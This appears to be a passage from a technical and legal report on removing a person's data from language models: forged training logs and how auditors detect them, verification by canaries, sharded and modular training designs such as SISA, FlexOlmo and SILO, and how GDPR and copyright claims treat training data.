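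Thudi and colleagues tried this on a small network that reads handwritten digits. For each step to be forged, they drew many random batches from the remaining data and kept the one whose result came closest to the recorded parameters. With batches of 1,000 images, the difference was only about 0.000001. They conclude that unlearning is a property of the procedure a company follows and that an auditor has to examine it. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) also describes definitions based on a retrained model as generally impossible to audit, and proposes a statistical test on the model's outputs instead.

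### Catching a forged log

Repeating a training step rarely gives exactly the same result, because the hardware may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. A forged step can pass only if its error is small enough to look like rounding noise. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured the forgery error and the noise on four small networks. At standard precision, repeating a step on the same hardware changed the parameters by at most about 0.000001. When a forger had to replace every example in a batch, the error was at least 10,000 times larger than the noise. An auditor who knew the normal level of noise would easily detect such a forgery.

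A forgery is much harder for the auditor to detect in the writer's case. When Suliman and colleagues replaced only one example in a batch of 100 and used bfloat16, a lower-precision format, the forged error was sometimes no larger than the noise and sometimes about ten times as large. It was smallest when the model already predicted the example well, because such an example hardly affects the training step. Large models commonly train at low precision, and if the invented company's batches hold 4 million tokens, one post makes up about 1/4,000 of a batch.

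The auditor also has to find the forged steps. At that batch size, pretraining takes a million steps, and the 40 posts appear in at most 40 of them. If the auditor repeats 1,000 steps chosen at random, the chance that they include a forged step is about 4%.

Using the original hardware and software with a fixed order of calculation removes the noise, so any mismatch would reveal a forgery. But when Suliman and colleagues used different hardware, even correctly recorded steps didn't match exactly, so an auditor with the wrong machine could reject an accurate log. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) suggests statistical tests on the batches, which may look unnatural if a whole category of data is missing, but omitting forty posts on assorted subjects would not leave such a gap.

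The company could also deposit its log with a third party before anyone asks for deletion. Thudi and colleagues doubt this is enough, because the company could still produce a second log, and a rule against training more than once would be hard to enforce.

### When doing nothing passes the test

A company doesn't need to forge anything if the test can't detect the data. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the writer's 40 posts raise the probability of a sentence by 0.01 on average, while random choices in training make it vary with a standard deviation of 0.1. An auditor tests whether the probability is suspiciously high and sets the threshold so that only 5% of models honestly retrained without the posts fail. A company that did nothing to remove the posts would then fail about 6% of the time.

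More measurements would strengthen the test, and so would controlling the random choices in training. In the experiments by Sarmasarkar and colleagues, the auditor knew the starting parameters and the order of the data, which removes much of the variation. But the auditor also had dozens of training runs for comparison, and nobody will supply that many for a model pretrained on 4 trillion tokens.

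Tiwary and colleagues avoid the variation between runs by having the provider compare its model before and after the edit. For each token in a response, the provider subtracts the log-probability under the edited model from the log-probability under the original, then averages the differences. If the averages are clearly higher for the deleted data than for retained data, the provider can show the user that gap. Three of the eleven methods usually left too small a gap, so Tiwary and colleagues added a training stage that widens it to a target of 6. At that target, each token of the deleted text becomes about 400 times less likely on average.

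Passing this test is evidence that the company did something to the data, which is more than most users get now, but it is not evidence that the model resembles a retrained one. If the model had never memorised a post, honest retraining would leave almost no gap, so the company would fail the test even though it had done exactly what the definition requires.

To keep outsiders from noticing the gap, the second stage of the method drafts answers with the original model, rejects any draft that the comparison flags, and tries again with the rejected words blocked. This scores very well on the benchmarks, but the company is still running the model trained on the person's data, with what amounts to an elaborate output filter around it.

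### Proofs and planted evidence

A company could use a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof to show that it trained a model as stated, without revealing anything else, including the data and the parameters. In *zkUnlearner*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) extend existing proofs of training with a mask that switches off chosen examples, so that the proof covers training without them. They also propose defences against forged batches.

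Such a proof addresses the objection that nobody can see the procedure, but only for the data it names. Thudi and colleagues point out that a company could still choose substitute examples and truthfully prove that it had calculated with those. They think an auditor would also need control over where the data came from. A proof that the writer's 40 files were switched off doesn't cover the forum's copies, and the verifier must still check that the model in the proof is the one customers use. Thudi and colleagues expect this kind of verification to be too expensive for an ordinary user and suggest that a regulator could pay for it.

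People can use canaries to test for deletion themselves. If the writer had hidden a random number in each post before publishing it, they could check how the numbers rank after the company announces the deletion. A high rank for a post's number would be good evidence that the company has not removed that post.

An ordinary rank after the request proves much less unless the number ranked high beforehand, so the writer should run the test before and after. Even a clear drop could mean that the company found the numbers and suppressed only those. Some verification schemes instead use a backdoor, a planted pattern that makes the model respond in a particular way until the data is gone. Sarmasarkar and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a dishonest provider can cheat these schemes too. A canary can therefore show that a company ignored a request, but it can't confirm that the company removed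 the data.

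## Training models so that data can be withdrawn later

Removing data from a finished model is hard because ordinary training lets every example affect the same parameters. A developer can make removal much easier by deciding before training which parts of the system each source may affect. To withdraw a source, the developer then retrains or deletes only the parts that source could affect. The invented company didn't do this, so these designs can't help with its existing chatbot, but it could use them for its next model.

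### Separate models for separate shards

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard design, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training). The developer divides the training examples at random into shards and trains a separate model on each, without exchanging updates between models. The system answers by taking a majority vote of the models or averaging their probabilities. When someone withdraws an example, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. This is exact unlearning, because no other model used the example.

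With 20 shards, one request means retraining on 5% of the data. But if 100 requests are spread randomly across the shards, the probability that a given shard is unaffected is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so the company has to retrain almost everything. The table shows the amount of retraining as a multiple of one full training run.

| Requests | Handled one at a time | Handled in one batch |
|---|---|---|
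| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 60 | 3 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.99 |

Batching helps because the company retrains a shard only once, even if five requests fall in it. However, a company with one ordinary model could also collect 100 requests and retrain once, so shards save almost no computation at that volume. Bourtoule and colleagues put the limit for useful savings at about three requests per shard, which is 60 requests here.

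Checkpoints further reduce the amount of retraining. The developer divides each shard into slices, adds them to the training data one at a time, and saves the model before each addition. Retraining can then start from the last checkpoint saved before the withdrawn example was added. For a single request, this saves at most a third of the work on average, because later stages use more data and take longer. With five requests in one shard, the earliest affected slice is usually near the start, and the saving drops to about 5%.

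If the writer's 40 posts were scattered at random over 20 shards, they would end up in about 17 of them. Keeping each author's work together would reduce that to one, although the forum's copies could still be in other shards. Bourtoule and colleagues also suggest grouping people who are likely to request deletion into small shards, but they warn that this may make predictions less fair.

Sharding also lowers accuracy, because each model learns from less data. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, unlearning was 4.63 times faster than full retraining for eight requests on shopping records and 2.45 times faster for 18 requests on pictures of house numbers, and accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories of pictures, unlearning was only 1.36 times faster for 39 requests, and the share of pictures with the correct label among the model's top five guesses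 fell by 19 points. In a test on another picture dataset, starting every model from one already trained on public pictures kept that loss below 1 point with ten shards, but the guarantee then doesn't cover the shared starting model.

Language models require even more retraining. A twentieth of the invented company's corpus is 200 billion tokens, which is a lot to retrain on to remove 40,000 tokens of posts. Smaller shards would reduce the retraining for each request, but *SoK* (2026) notes that the company would then have more models to train and maintain. *FIT to Forget* (2026) calls exact methods such as SISA prohibitively expensive for modern language models.

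### Deleting by subtraction

*Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (Tavory, Gade and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids most retraining by storing part of the model as running totals. The method uses a small random sample of the data, 0.5% in the main tests, to train a base model and a set of bins that group similar inputs. Both then stay fixed. The full dataset is used only to update each bin's count and its total of the base model's errors. To make a prediction, the system corrects the base model's output by the average error in the matching bins.

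To withdraw an example, the system subtracts it from the totals. For the earlier mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10, it would store a total of 16 and a count of 4. Removing the 10 leaves a total of 6 and a count of 3, so the new mean is exactly 2, whereas the influence function estimated 2.5.

If the withdrawn example was in the small sample, the company must rebuild the system. The chance that the sample included at least one of 40 posts is 18%. With three copies of the system, each built from its own sample, the chance that all three need rebuilding at once is about 0.6%.

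The researchers tested 15 datasets of images, text and tables. One version, which can remove an example's label but not the example itself, came within 2 percentage points of SISA's accuracy on 11 of them. On tasks with few possible labels, its expected deletion time was 4 to 483 times shorter. Removing the whole example requires a less accurate version. The method works best with few labels, so it is poorly suited to language models, which choose among many thousands of tokens at every step.

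### A component for each data owner

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia et al., 2025) divides a language model by data owner. The model is a mixture of experts, in which each layer has several parallel blocks of parameters (experts) and a router that selects which of them process each token.

The developers first train a public model. Each owner takes a copy, adds a new expert, and trains only that expert and its entry in the router. The public expert stays active during this training, which helps keep separately trained experts compatible. Owners hand over their trained experts but not their data. The combined model compares each token's internal representation with the router entries and uses the experts that match best. An owner can withdraw by having their expert and its router entry deleted, which requires no retraining. The removal is exact because no other parameters were trained on that owner's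 data.

An optional step weakens this guarantee. After combining the experts, the developers can tune all the router entries together on public text that resembles the owners' data. If an expert is later removed, the remaining entries still partly reflect it, so exact withdrawal would mean repeating the tuning without it.

Shi and colleagues compared a version with four experts (public text, maths, educational text and code) with models trained on all the data together:

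| Model | Average score on 24 tasks |
|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 |
| FlexOlmo without router tuning | 46.7 |
| FlexOlmo with router tuning | 47.8 |
| Joint training, same compute, half the data | 46.3 |
| Joint training, twice the compute, all the data | 51.5 |

The separation therefore did not lower scores at equal compute, but it lowered them by 3.7 points compared with a model that used all the data. The largest version had eight experts and 37 billion parameters, of which 20 billion were active for each token. Deleting its news expert made it worse at writing news and hardly changed its results on unrelated tasks.

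That test measured performance, not whether the model could still reproduce the articles. The owners were also simulated. The researchers used a classifier to pick out the news from the same web crawl that supplied the public text, so any article the classifier missed would have stayed in the public model's training data.

Sharing an expert can also reveal some of its training data. The model with the maths expert reproduced the continuation almost exactly for 0.7% of 10,000 maths documents when given the first 32 tokens of each, compared with 0.1% for the public model. *MetaMoE* (2026) adds that a FlexOlmo router entry starts as the average of numerical summaries of the owner's documents, and that this average reveals more when the owner has few documents. MetaMoE's own design mixes public documents into the average.

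*FlexMoRE* (2026) makes the experts smaller by storing many of them as compressed changes to the public one, and still lets data owners opt out at inference time. *EMO* (2026) also divides a model into separable groups of experts, but the groups form by subject during training, so leaving one out would remove a subject area rather than one owner's data.

Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) found in *Train Separately, Merge Together* that when such a model was turned into a chatbot, its experts could not learn some skills while the shared layers stayed fixed. An expert for using software tools scored 20.3 with those layers fixed and 46.4 when its training could also change the model's input and output layers. The researchers therefore let each expert's training change some shared layers, then averaged the changed layers. The combined model scored 49.1 overall, close to the 50.5 from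 complete retraining.

Deleting one of these experts would leave its contribution in the averaged layers. A company could probably remove that contribution exactly by re-averaging the other experts' saved layers and retraining the router, but Morrison and colleagues designed the system for easier upgrades and did not test withdrawal.

### Keeping text outside the parameters

A developer can also keep sensitive text out of training and let the model look it up. In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on public-domain text and permissively licensed software, and put copyrighted and private text in a searchable store.

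For every token in the store, the system saves a list of numbers that represents the text before it. When the model answers, the system finds the stored passages most similar to the text so far and converts the tokens that followed them into probabilities. It then mixes these with the model's own:

final probability = λ × model's probability + (1 − λ) × store's probability

Suppose λ is 0.5, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, and the store gives it 0.90. The final probability is 0.67. If the writer withdraws a post and the remaining matches give "all" only 0.30, the final probability drops to 0.37. The developer only has to delete the post's entries, and can do this for a single document. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that deletion from a system's memory should cover summaries as well as the original entries.

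Min and colleagues measured perplexity, where lower is better, on eight kinds of text. Their model averaged 19.0 without the store and 12.0 with it. Pythia, a similar-sized model trained mostly on text without permissive licences, averaged 11.3. A simpler method, which finds a relevant passage and adds it to the prompt, lowered their model's average only to 16.9. Chatbots that search the web use a version of that method, but deleting a page from the search index doesn't remove it from a model that also trained on it.

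The researchers tested withdrawal with the Harry Potter books. They measured how well the system predicted each book with the other six in the store, and again after removing those six. Average perplexity rose from 12.9 to 16.5, close to the 17.4 of the model with no store. Books benefited less from the store than other kinds of text did. Even with the other six Harry Potter books in the store, the system did worse than Pythia, which had a perplexity of 10.1.

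Each kind of text in these tests had its own store, and the largest held about 1 billion tokens. RETRO, an earlier system, searched trillions of tokens, so size alone doesn't rule out a larger store. But SILO saves 2,048 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, the invented company's 4 trillion tokens would need about 16 petabytes before compression, and searching already makes answers considerably slower. Min and colleagues also say that developers may still need consent to include a copyrighted work in a store, and that the model can copy from that work.

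### Choosing which predictions to support

With an expert or a store, an owner's data is either available or withdrawn. *AI's data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques*, a 2025 position paper from OpenMined, proposes finer control. Under attribution-based control, owners decide which predictions their data may support, and users decide which sources to rely on. The writer could allow the posts to be used for answers about cooking but not for imitating the writer's style.

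The proposal divides what a model learns into general skills, such as grammar and reasoning, and information specific to a source. During training, differential privacy would keep details from individual sources out of the shared parameters. The source-specific information would stay in separate parts of the model, on servers that the data owners control. To answer a question, the system would contact those servers, and each owner's rules would determine whether that owner's part contributes. Encryption would keep the data private during the calculation. Owners could withdraw their data by no longer contributing.

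OpenMined acknowledges three untested assumptions: that networks can separate general from specific information, that developers can divide the specific part by source, and that the parts combine efficiently. The first is difficult because, as with VaultGemma, a theme that runs through all 40 posts could still enter the shared parameters unless the privacy guarantee covered each owner as a whole. FlexOlmo and SILO give some support to the second and third, but only with a few large owners or a store that one developer controls. Much of the OpenMined paper's own evidence on accuracy comes from recognising handwritten digits, which is far easier than answering questions.

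### Why each person can't have a component

Each FlexOlmo expert adds about 4.3 billion parameters, or 8.6 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so storing one expert for each of a million writers would take 8.6 petabytes. Each expert was trained on 50 billion tokens. An expert trained on the writer's 40,000 tokens would probably memorise the posts and learn little else, which would make the posts easier to extract.

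Smaller components reduce the storage needed. *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale* (2025) merges up to 2,500 separately fine-tuned models so that each one's data can be removed exactly. That many models could serve a company's clients, but not everyone whose writing is on the web. The coded ensembles described earlier need far fewer models than sources, but removing one source can disable half of the models.

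Writers could instead share an expert through an association. If one member left, the association would have to retrain the expert without that member's work, which is the same problem as with sharding but on a smaller scale. For an individual, a searchable store is more practical because deleting one post from it requires no retraining.

### What remains after withdrawal

Deleting the writer's expert or store entries doesn't remove the forum's copies, which may be in another owner's expert or in the public model. A search for matching text may also miss altered or fragmentary versions. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on datasets built from such versions of a passage, with no matching run of tokens long enough to count as a copy under their definition. The models could still complete the passage word for word.

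The shared base is a particular risk because every version of the system uses it. Min and colleagues chose their training text by licence and did not filter out personal information. An openly licensed page about the writer's illness could therefore have entered SILO's parameters, and emptying the store would not remove it.

The writer's posts may also have influenced later models, if the company trained them on a chatbot's answers and some of those answers drew on the posts. Deleting the posts from the chatbot would not change those models. To trace the effect, the company would need a record of which sources contributed to each answer, and would have to treat those answers as copies or derivatives of the posts. A searchable store makes such records possible because it shows which entries the system retrieved. A FlexOlmo router shows only which owner's expert was active, not which document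 contributed to the answer.

Releasing a model's weights makes withdrawal even harder. The FlexOlmo developers released theirs, so if they deleted an expert from their own copy, anyone who had already downloaded the model could still use that expert.

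## What a claimant must show under data protection and copyright law

The writer's complaint is about the invented company's existing chatbot, and what the writer must prove depends on the legal claim. EU data protection law covers information about an identifiable person, whoever wrote it, so it applies to both the writer's posts and the newspaper's profile of the writer. Copyright covers the writer's own wording wherever it appears, so it applies to the forum's copies but not to the profile.

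### Consent, objection and erasure

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal basis for every use of personal data. If the basis is consent, the person can withdraw it at any time without giving a reason. Withdrawal doesn't make the earlier use unlawful, but the company must then erase the data unless it has another legal basis for keeping it. A developer that collects text from millions of websites can't ask everyone whose name appears there, and if it relied on consent, it could never be sure of keeping the data.

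Most developers therefore rely on legitimate interest, the legal basis that King and Meinhardt say gives companies the most latitude. According to *European Data Protection Board adopts opinion on AI Models*, analysts see it as the only basis that fits how leading developers train their models. The company must identify a lawful and specific interest, show that it needs the personal data to pursue it, and check that the interests of the people concerned don't outweigh its own. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, accepts that building a chatbot can be a legitimate interest. But the company doesn't need personal data if a model trained without it would serve the purpose.

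When a company relies on legitimate interest, the writer has no consent to withdraw but can object based on their particular situation, for example that the posts reveal an illness. The company must then stop using the data unless it can demonstrate compelling grounds that override the writer's interests, or needs the data for legal claims. The writer is entitled to erasure if the objection succeeds or the use was unlawful.

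None of these rights depends on whether the data changed the model. The writer does need to know that the company has the data. The GDPR's right of access helps, because it lets people ask a company whether it is using their data and obtain a copy.

The search itself can be difficult. According to an article by Lokke Moerel, a law professor at Tilburg University, for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the French regulator accepts that a developer may be unable to find one person in anonymised training data. It suggests that the person supply an exact copy of the content for the developer to look up. Moerel objects that developers often change documents when preparing them for training, so a failed search doesn't show that the content was left out. The writer's posts are relatively easy to find because they have known addresses and distinctive sentences, but the search would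 still have to allow for altered copies.

### Whether the model holds personal data

Erasing the posts from the company's stored corpus does not change the chatbot. The writer's rights extend to the chatbot's parameters only if those parameters are personal data.

Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that storing a language model doesn't count as processing personal data, because after training the model "lacks the necessary direct, targeted association to individuals" (quoted in Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach*, 2024). On this view, people could still demand information, correction or deletion concerning a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not concerning the model itself.

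Five months later, the EDPB rejected the idea that models are always anonymous. It says that personal data can remain "absorbed" in the parameters even though nobody can isolate a record there. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it, or of obtaining such data through queries, is insignificant for every person whose data the developer used. Regulators assess this case by case, considering all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model fine-tuned to imitate someone's voice can't be anonymous, because it is designed to provide personal data.

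The developer has to supply the evidence. Its documentation should describe where the data came from, what the developer did to prevent identification, and how the model performed in tests such as extraction and membership inference. If a regulator can't confirm from the documentation that the precautions worked, the regulator can find that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

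In a footnote on membership inference, the EDPB cites a paper by Zhang and colleagues arguing that these tests can't prove a model was trained on someone's data. This is compatible with the EDPB's position because accusers and developers have to show different things. Someone claiming their data was used needs a test with a known and very low false-positive rate. A developer claiming that its model is anonymous has to rule out realistic attacks, and even an attack that works only occasionally can be enough to defeat the claim.

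Few large chatbots are likely to meet the EDPB's standard. Researchers have extracted long passages of books from several, and the German federal regulator, BfDI (2025), says that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) adds that models store facts about people without storing the exact text. The EDPB lists differential privacy as one precaution, but a guarantee like VaultGemma's protects a single sequence of text rather than a person.

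If the developer trained unlawfully, a regulator can fine it or order it to erase the affected data. If the developer can't erase that data alone, the regulator can order it to erase the whole dataset or even the model. To decide whether a measure is proportionate, the regulator must consider factors such as the volume of personal data and the cost and feasibility of compliance. An order to delete a model because of 40 posts among 4 trillion tokens would be very hard to justify.

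The EDPB also considers that if a developer trains a model unlawfully but can show that the model is anonymous, the unlawful training shouldn't affect the model's later use. Claims against the model, as opposed to the dataset, are therefore strongest when the model has memorised personal data. A person whose data left no recoverable trace in the model may have little claim against it, even if the developer had no right to collect the data.

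### Rulings, complaints and a proposed amendment

In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a consumer group's request for an injunction to stop Meta from training on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. After a preliminary assessment, the court accepted Meta's reliance on legitimate interest, partly because users could object before the training began.

Complaints about particular answers have relied on a different rule, the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate. The privacy group noyb complained in 2024 that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. In 2025 it complained that the chatbot had falsely said a Norwegian man murdered two of his children. noyb did not have to trace either answer to a training document, because the answer itself was the evidence and a false statement may have no source.

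In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to say explicitly that developers may rely on legitimate interest for AI, subject to the same balancing of interests. The draft would also give people an unconditional right to object, so they would no longer need personal reasons. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to the proposal before it can take effect.

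People in the United States generally have weaker rights over training data. In *Keeping consumer rights top of mind with AI considerations*, Jessani counts more than 20 comprehensive state privacy laws but notes that they generally provide no broad right to opt out of AI training.

### Whether these rights help

Moerel argues that individual rights over training data do little to protect people. Regulators already expect developers to remove as much personal data as possible before training, so the rights apply to less data. Deleting a document from the dataset doesn't change existing models, and may not change what the next one produces. Keeping traceable records so that people can exercise their rights makes it easier to identify them, which defeats the purpose of anonymisation. Opt-out lists also put the work on individuals, and most will never sign up. Moerel proposes that developers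 instead anonymise the data of private individuals and block outputs about them on request.

The experiments described earlier support part of this argument. One person's documents usually have little effect on a large model, and no current method reliably removes them. An output filter will often help more when someone's only concern is that a chatbot reveals their address.

Noyb replies that technology has to follow the law, so a company that can't correct or erase data about people shouldn't use its system to generate such data. The EDPB also treats individual rights as practical safeguards, and suggests that developers wait a reasonable time between collecting data and training on it, so that people can object while removal is still easy. People could also report personal data that a model has memorised and explain how to reproduce the output, which would let the developer check whether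 an unlearning method had worked.

King and Meinhardt agree that individual rights can't address harms to society as a whole. But they recommend making the rights easier to use, with intermediaries that exercise them on people's behalf.

Moerel's argument is persuasive for people who want to change what a chatbot produces. It is much weaker against the writer's complaint about consent, because someone who never agreed to the use of their work has a reason to want it removed from the dataset even if the chatbot's answers stay the same.

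### Copying for training

Verfassungsblog (2025) distinguishes between copyright claims over the copying needed for training, the trained model itself, and its output. For a claim over training copies, the owner has to show that the developer copied the work, regardless of whether the work influenced the model.

In the EU, copying for training can be lawful without permission. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive allows anyone to copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, which means automated analysis that produces information such as patterns and trends. Copyright owners can opt out by expressly reserving their rights, and for online content the reservation should be machine-readable. Adding a reservation after a work has been collected doesn't make the earlier copying unlawful. If the writer hadn't reserved their rights when the company's crawler copied the work, the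 training claim would probably fail in the EU.

A copyright claim can fail even when the use is beyond doubt, as a German case shows. The photographer Robert Kneschke found one of his pictures listed in a public dataset compiled by LAION, a non-profit organisation. In December 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Hamburg rejected his claim. The website that offered the picture had reserved rights in ordinary prose, and he hadn't shown that software could recognise such a reservation when LAION collected the data in 2021.

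The evidence problem is more basic in *Like Company v Google*, the first case on generative AI to reach the EU's Court of Justice. The Hungarian news publisher Like Company claims that Google trained its Gemini models on the publisher's articles. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, found nothing to support the assumption that Google used the articles for training (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 3 November 2026). He therefore recommended that the court decline to answer the questions about training.

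He nevertheless considers that the text-and-data-mining exception generally covers the training of language models, according to the court's summary in a Spanish press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). However, Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, reports that on this view developers may not collect material from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites and shadow libraries. The opinion doesn't bind the judges, who have yet to rule.

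In the United States, the copyright owner has to prove copying, and a developer that relies on fair use has to prove that defence. In September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld a finding that Ross Intelligence infringed copyright when it trained a legal search tool on material from Westlaw, a legal database owned by Thomson Reuters, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training* (2026) reports. Ross's tool answered questions with judicial opinions, so the case didn't depend on Westlaw's text appearing in the answers. The ruling may not settle claims about chatbots. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the court stressed this was not a generative AI case.

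### How Bartz v Anthropic identified the books

In Bartz v Anthropic, three authors sued Anthropic, the developer of Claude. The judge ruled in June 2025 that training on their books was fair use, but that keeping pirated books in a permanent library was not. Anthropic had stored more than 7 million pirated books and settled the case for $1.5 billion, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*.

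The settlement covered about 480,000 works, at roughly $3,000 each. A book qualified if Anthropic had downloaded it from either of two pirate libraries, it had an ISBN or an Amazon identifier, and its owner had registered the copyright with the US Copyright Office within certain time limits. The lawyers could therefore identify the covered works by comparing file catalogues with registration records. Nobody had to run a membership test or show that Claude had memorised a particular book.

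This approach works well for published books, but the writer's posts have no book numbers, and few bloggers register their work. The hypothetical company also collected the posts from a public website, so the argument about pirated copies wouldn't apply.

### Whether a model contains a work

If a model contains a copy of a work, the developer could face a claim wherever it distributes the model, even if the training took place in another country. Two European courts reached opposite results on this point in November 2025.

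In GEMA v OpenAI, the Munich Regional Court ruled that the parameters of GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained reproductions of the lyrics of nine German songs. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, had obtained the lyrics with simple prompts. The court compared the models' answers with the originals and decided that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. It also held that the text-and-data-mining exception didn't cover these reproductions, because storing a whole work goes beyond analysing it.

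A week earlier, the High Court in London had rejected a similar claim in Getty v Stability AI. Getty, a picture agency, had dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that training took place in the United Kingdom. It still argued that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, was itself an infringing copy that Stability AI had brought into the country. The judge found that the model's parameters did not store or reproduce Getty's pictures, so the model was not an infringing copy. Getty has taken the case to the Court of Appeal, as Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* explains.

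The courts disagree partly because they had different evidence. The Munich court had near-complete lyrics that the models had produced, whereas in the London case nobody had shown that the model stored the pictures in question. A court could accept both results by deciding separately for each work.

Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, expect US courts to do roughly that, finding a copy in a model only if the work is straightforward to extract. They consider this the most likely outcome under current law, but unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of these cases, and Cooper worked on the extraction studies described earlier.

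Results would be uneven, since those studies found that the same model had memorised much of one novel in its training data and effectively nothing of another. Even *The Da Vinci Code* might not qualify, because most of its memorised passages would each take more than 100,000 attempts to extract, and a judge may not consider that straightforward. This claim usually can't be made for an obscure blog post.

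### Copying in an answer

Szpunar considers the relevant part of Like Company's case to be its claim about the chatbot's answers. REVERA's *EU Court to Consider Lawfulness of AI Training on Copyrighted Works* recounts that a user had asked Google's chatbot to summarise an article, on one of the publisher's websites, about a singer's plan to put dolphins in Lake Balaton. Szpunar accepts that the chatbot presumably used the publisher's articles to answer such questions, because it can retrieve pages from the web. The publisher therefore has much better evidence for its claim about answers than for its claim about training.

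Szpunar says that the right to control copying depends on whether the chatbot reached the article unlawfully, for example by getting around a paywall. It also depends on whether the answer only reports facts or reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. The provider is responsible if such copying is inherent in its business model or if it hasn't taken credible and effective measures against it.

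This opinion concerns a special right for press publishers, which doesn't normally cover a personal blog. The writer would rely on an author's ordinary copyright, which protects wording but not ideas. An answer that makes the same argument in different words is therefore unlikely to infringe, however strongly the posts influenced it. The writer's copyright applies even if the model learned the wording from the forum's copy, so it mostly doesn't matter how influence is divided between the duplicates.

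If the chatbot searched the web when it answered, the company's logs may list the pages it retrieved. Those records are direct evidence of the source and don't require an influence estimate.

### Disclosure and presumptions of use

Claimants who can't see the training data need someone to make the developer disclose it. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027. The Commission's template asks large developers to list the top 10% of the web domains they collected from, by amount of content collected. A small personal site could easily fall outside that 10%, and the list doesn't show which pages the developer took from each domain. California has required developers to publish descriptions of their training datasets since January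 2026, but the descriptions don't have to name individual works.

Advocate General Szpunar has also considered a Belgian law that supports payment negotiations between press publishers and online services. The Court of Justice describes his opinion in *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026). He thinks a country may require services to give publishers the information needed to work out a payment, provided that the information is limited to what is necessary and the publishers keep it confidential. The law does not give this help to individual bloggers.

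In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other. In the *New York Times* case against OpenAI, the newspaper's lawyers and experts searched the training data on computers that OpenAI provided. Such a search gives much better evidence than a membership test, but few individuals could afford one.

Some lawmakers want to shift the burden of proof instead. A bill introduced in the French Senate in December 2025 would have courts presume that an AI provider used a protected work if some indication makes the use plausible, unless the provider shows that it did not. In the United States, the proposed TRAIN Act would let copyright owners seek a subpoena for training records if they believe in good faith that a developer used their work. If the developer didn't comply, courts would presume that it had copied the work.

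Such a presumption would make weak evidence much more useful. Membership tests can't prove that a work was used because their error rates are too high or too uncertain, but a positive result combined with a crawler's visit in the server logs might make use plausible. The company could then settle the question by searching its corpus, which it can do far more easily than the writer can. The burden would fall mainly on developers that kept poor records, since they might be unable to disprove a false accusation.

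### Orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has required several companies to delete models built on data they obtained or used unlawfully. Everalbum, a photo storage company, had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition, and a 2021 settlement required it to delete the models and algorithms as well as the pictures. A 2022 settlement required the company behind the Kurbo weight-loss app to delete algorithms derived from children's data.

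The FTC needed evidence of the unlawful conduct and of which models the company had developed with the data. It didn't have to measure how much any one person's data had changed a model. But individuals can only complain to the agency; they cannot obtain such orders themselves. These systems were also specialised and built around the data in question, which makes them very different from a chatbot trained on 4 trillion tokens, mostly from other people.

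### How often influence over one output matters

| Claim | Main question | Who has to prove what | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of consent (GDPR) | Use, then removal | The company proves that it had consent or another legal basis | Records of consent and withdrawal |
| Objection (GDPR) | Use, then removal | The person gives reasons; the company proves overriding grounds | The person's circumstances |
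| Erasure from a model (GDPR) | Removal | The company documents any claim that the model is anonymous | Personal data extracted from the model counts against the company |
| False statement (GDPR) | Content of an output | The company must be able to show that personal data is accurate | The answer itself |
| Training copies (EU copyright) | Use | The owner proves copying and a valid opt-out | A public dataset showed use in the LAION case, but the opt-out failed |
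| Training copies (US copyright) | Use | The owner proves copying; the developer proves fair use | Download and registration records in Bartz |
| Copy inside a model | Memorisation | The owner proves that the model contains the work | Lyrics obtained with simple prompts in GEMA |
| Copy in an answer | Copying in an output | The owner proves copying of protected expression | The answer, the original and evidence of access |
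| FTC deletion order | Use | The agency proves unlawful conduct, unless the company settles | The company's own records |

These claims don't normally require an estimate of how much a source influenced an output. Most depend on whether the source was used or removed. Claims about an output depend on whether it is accurate or copies protected wording, which a person can usually investigate by comparing texts. Lemley and Cooper count more than a hundred pending US lawsuits over generative AI, so courts may yet find other uses for influence estimates.

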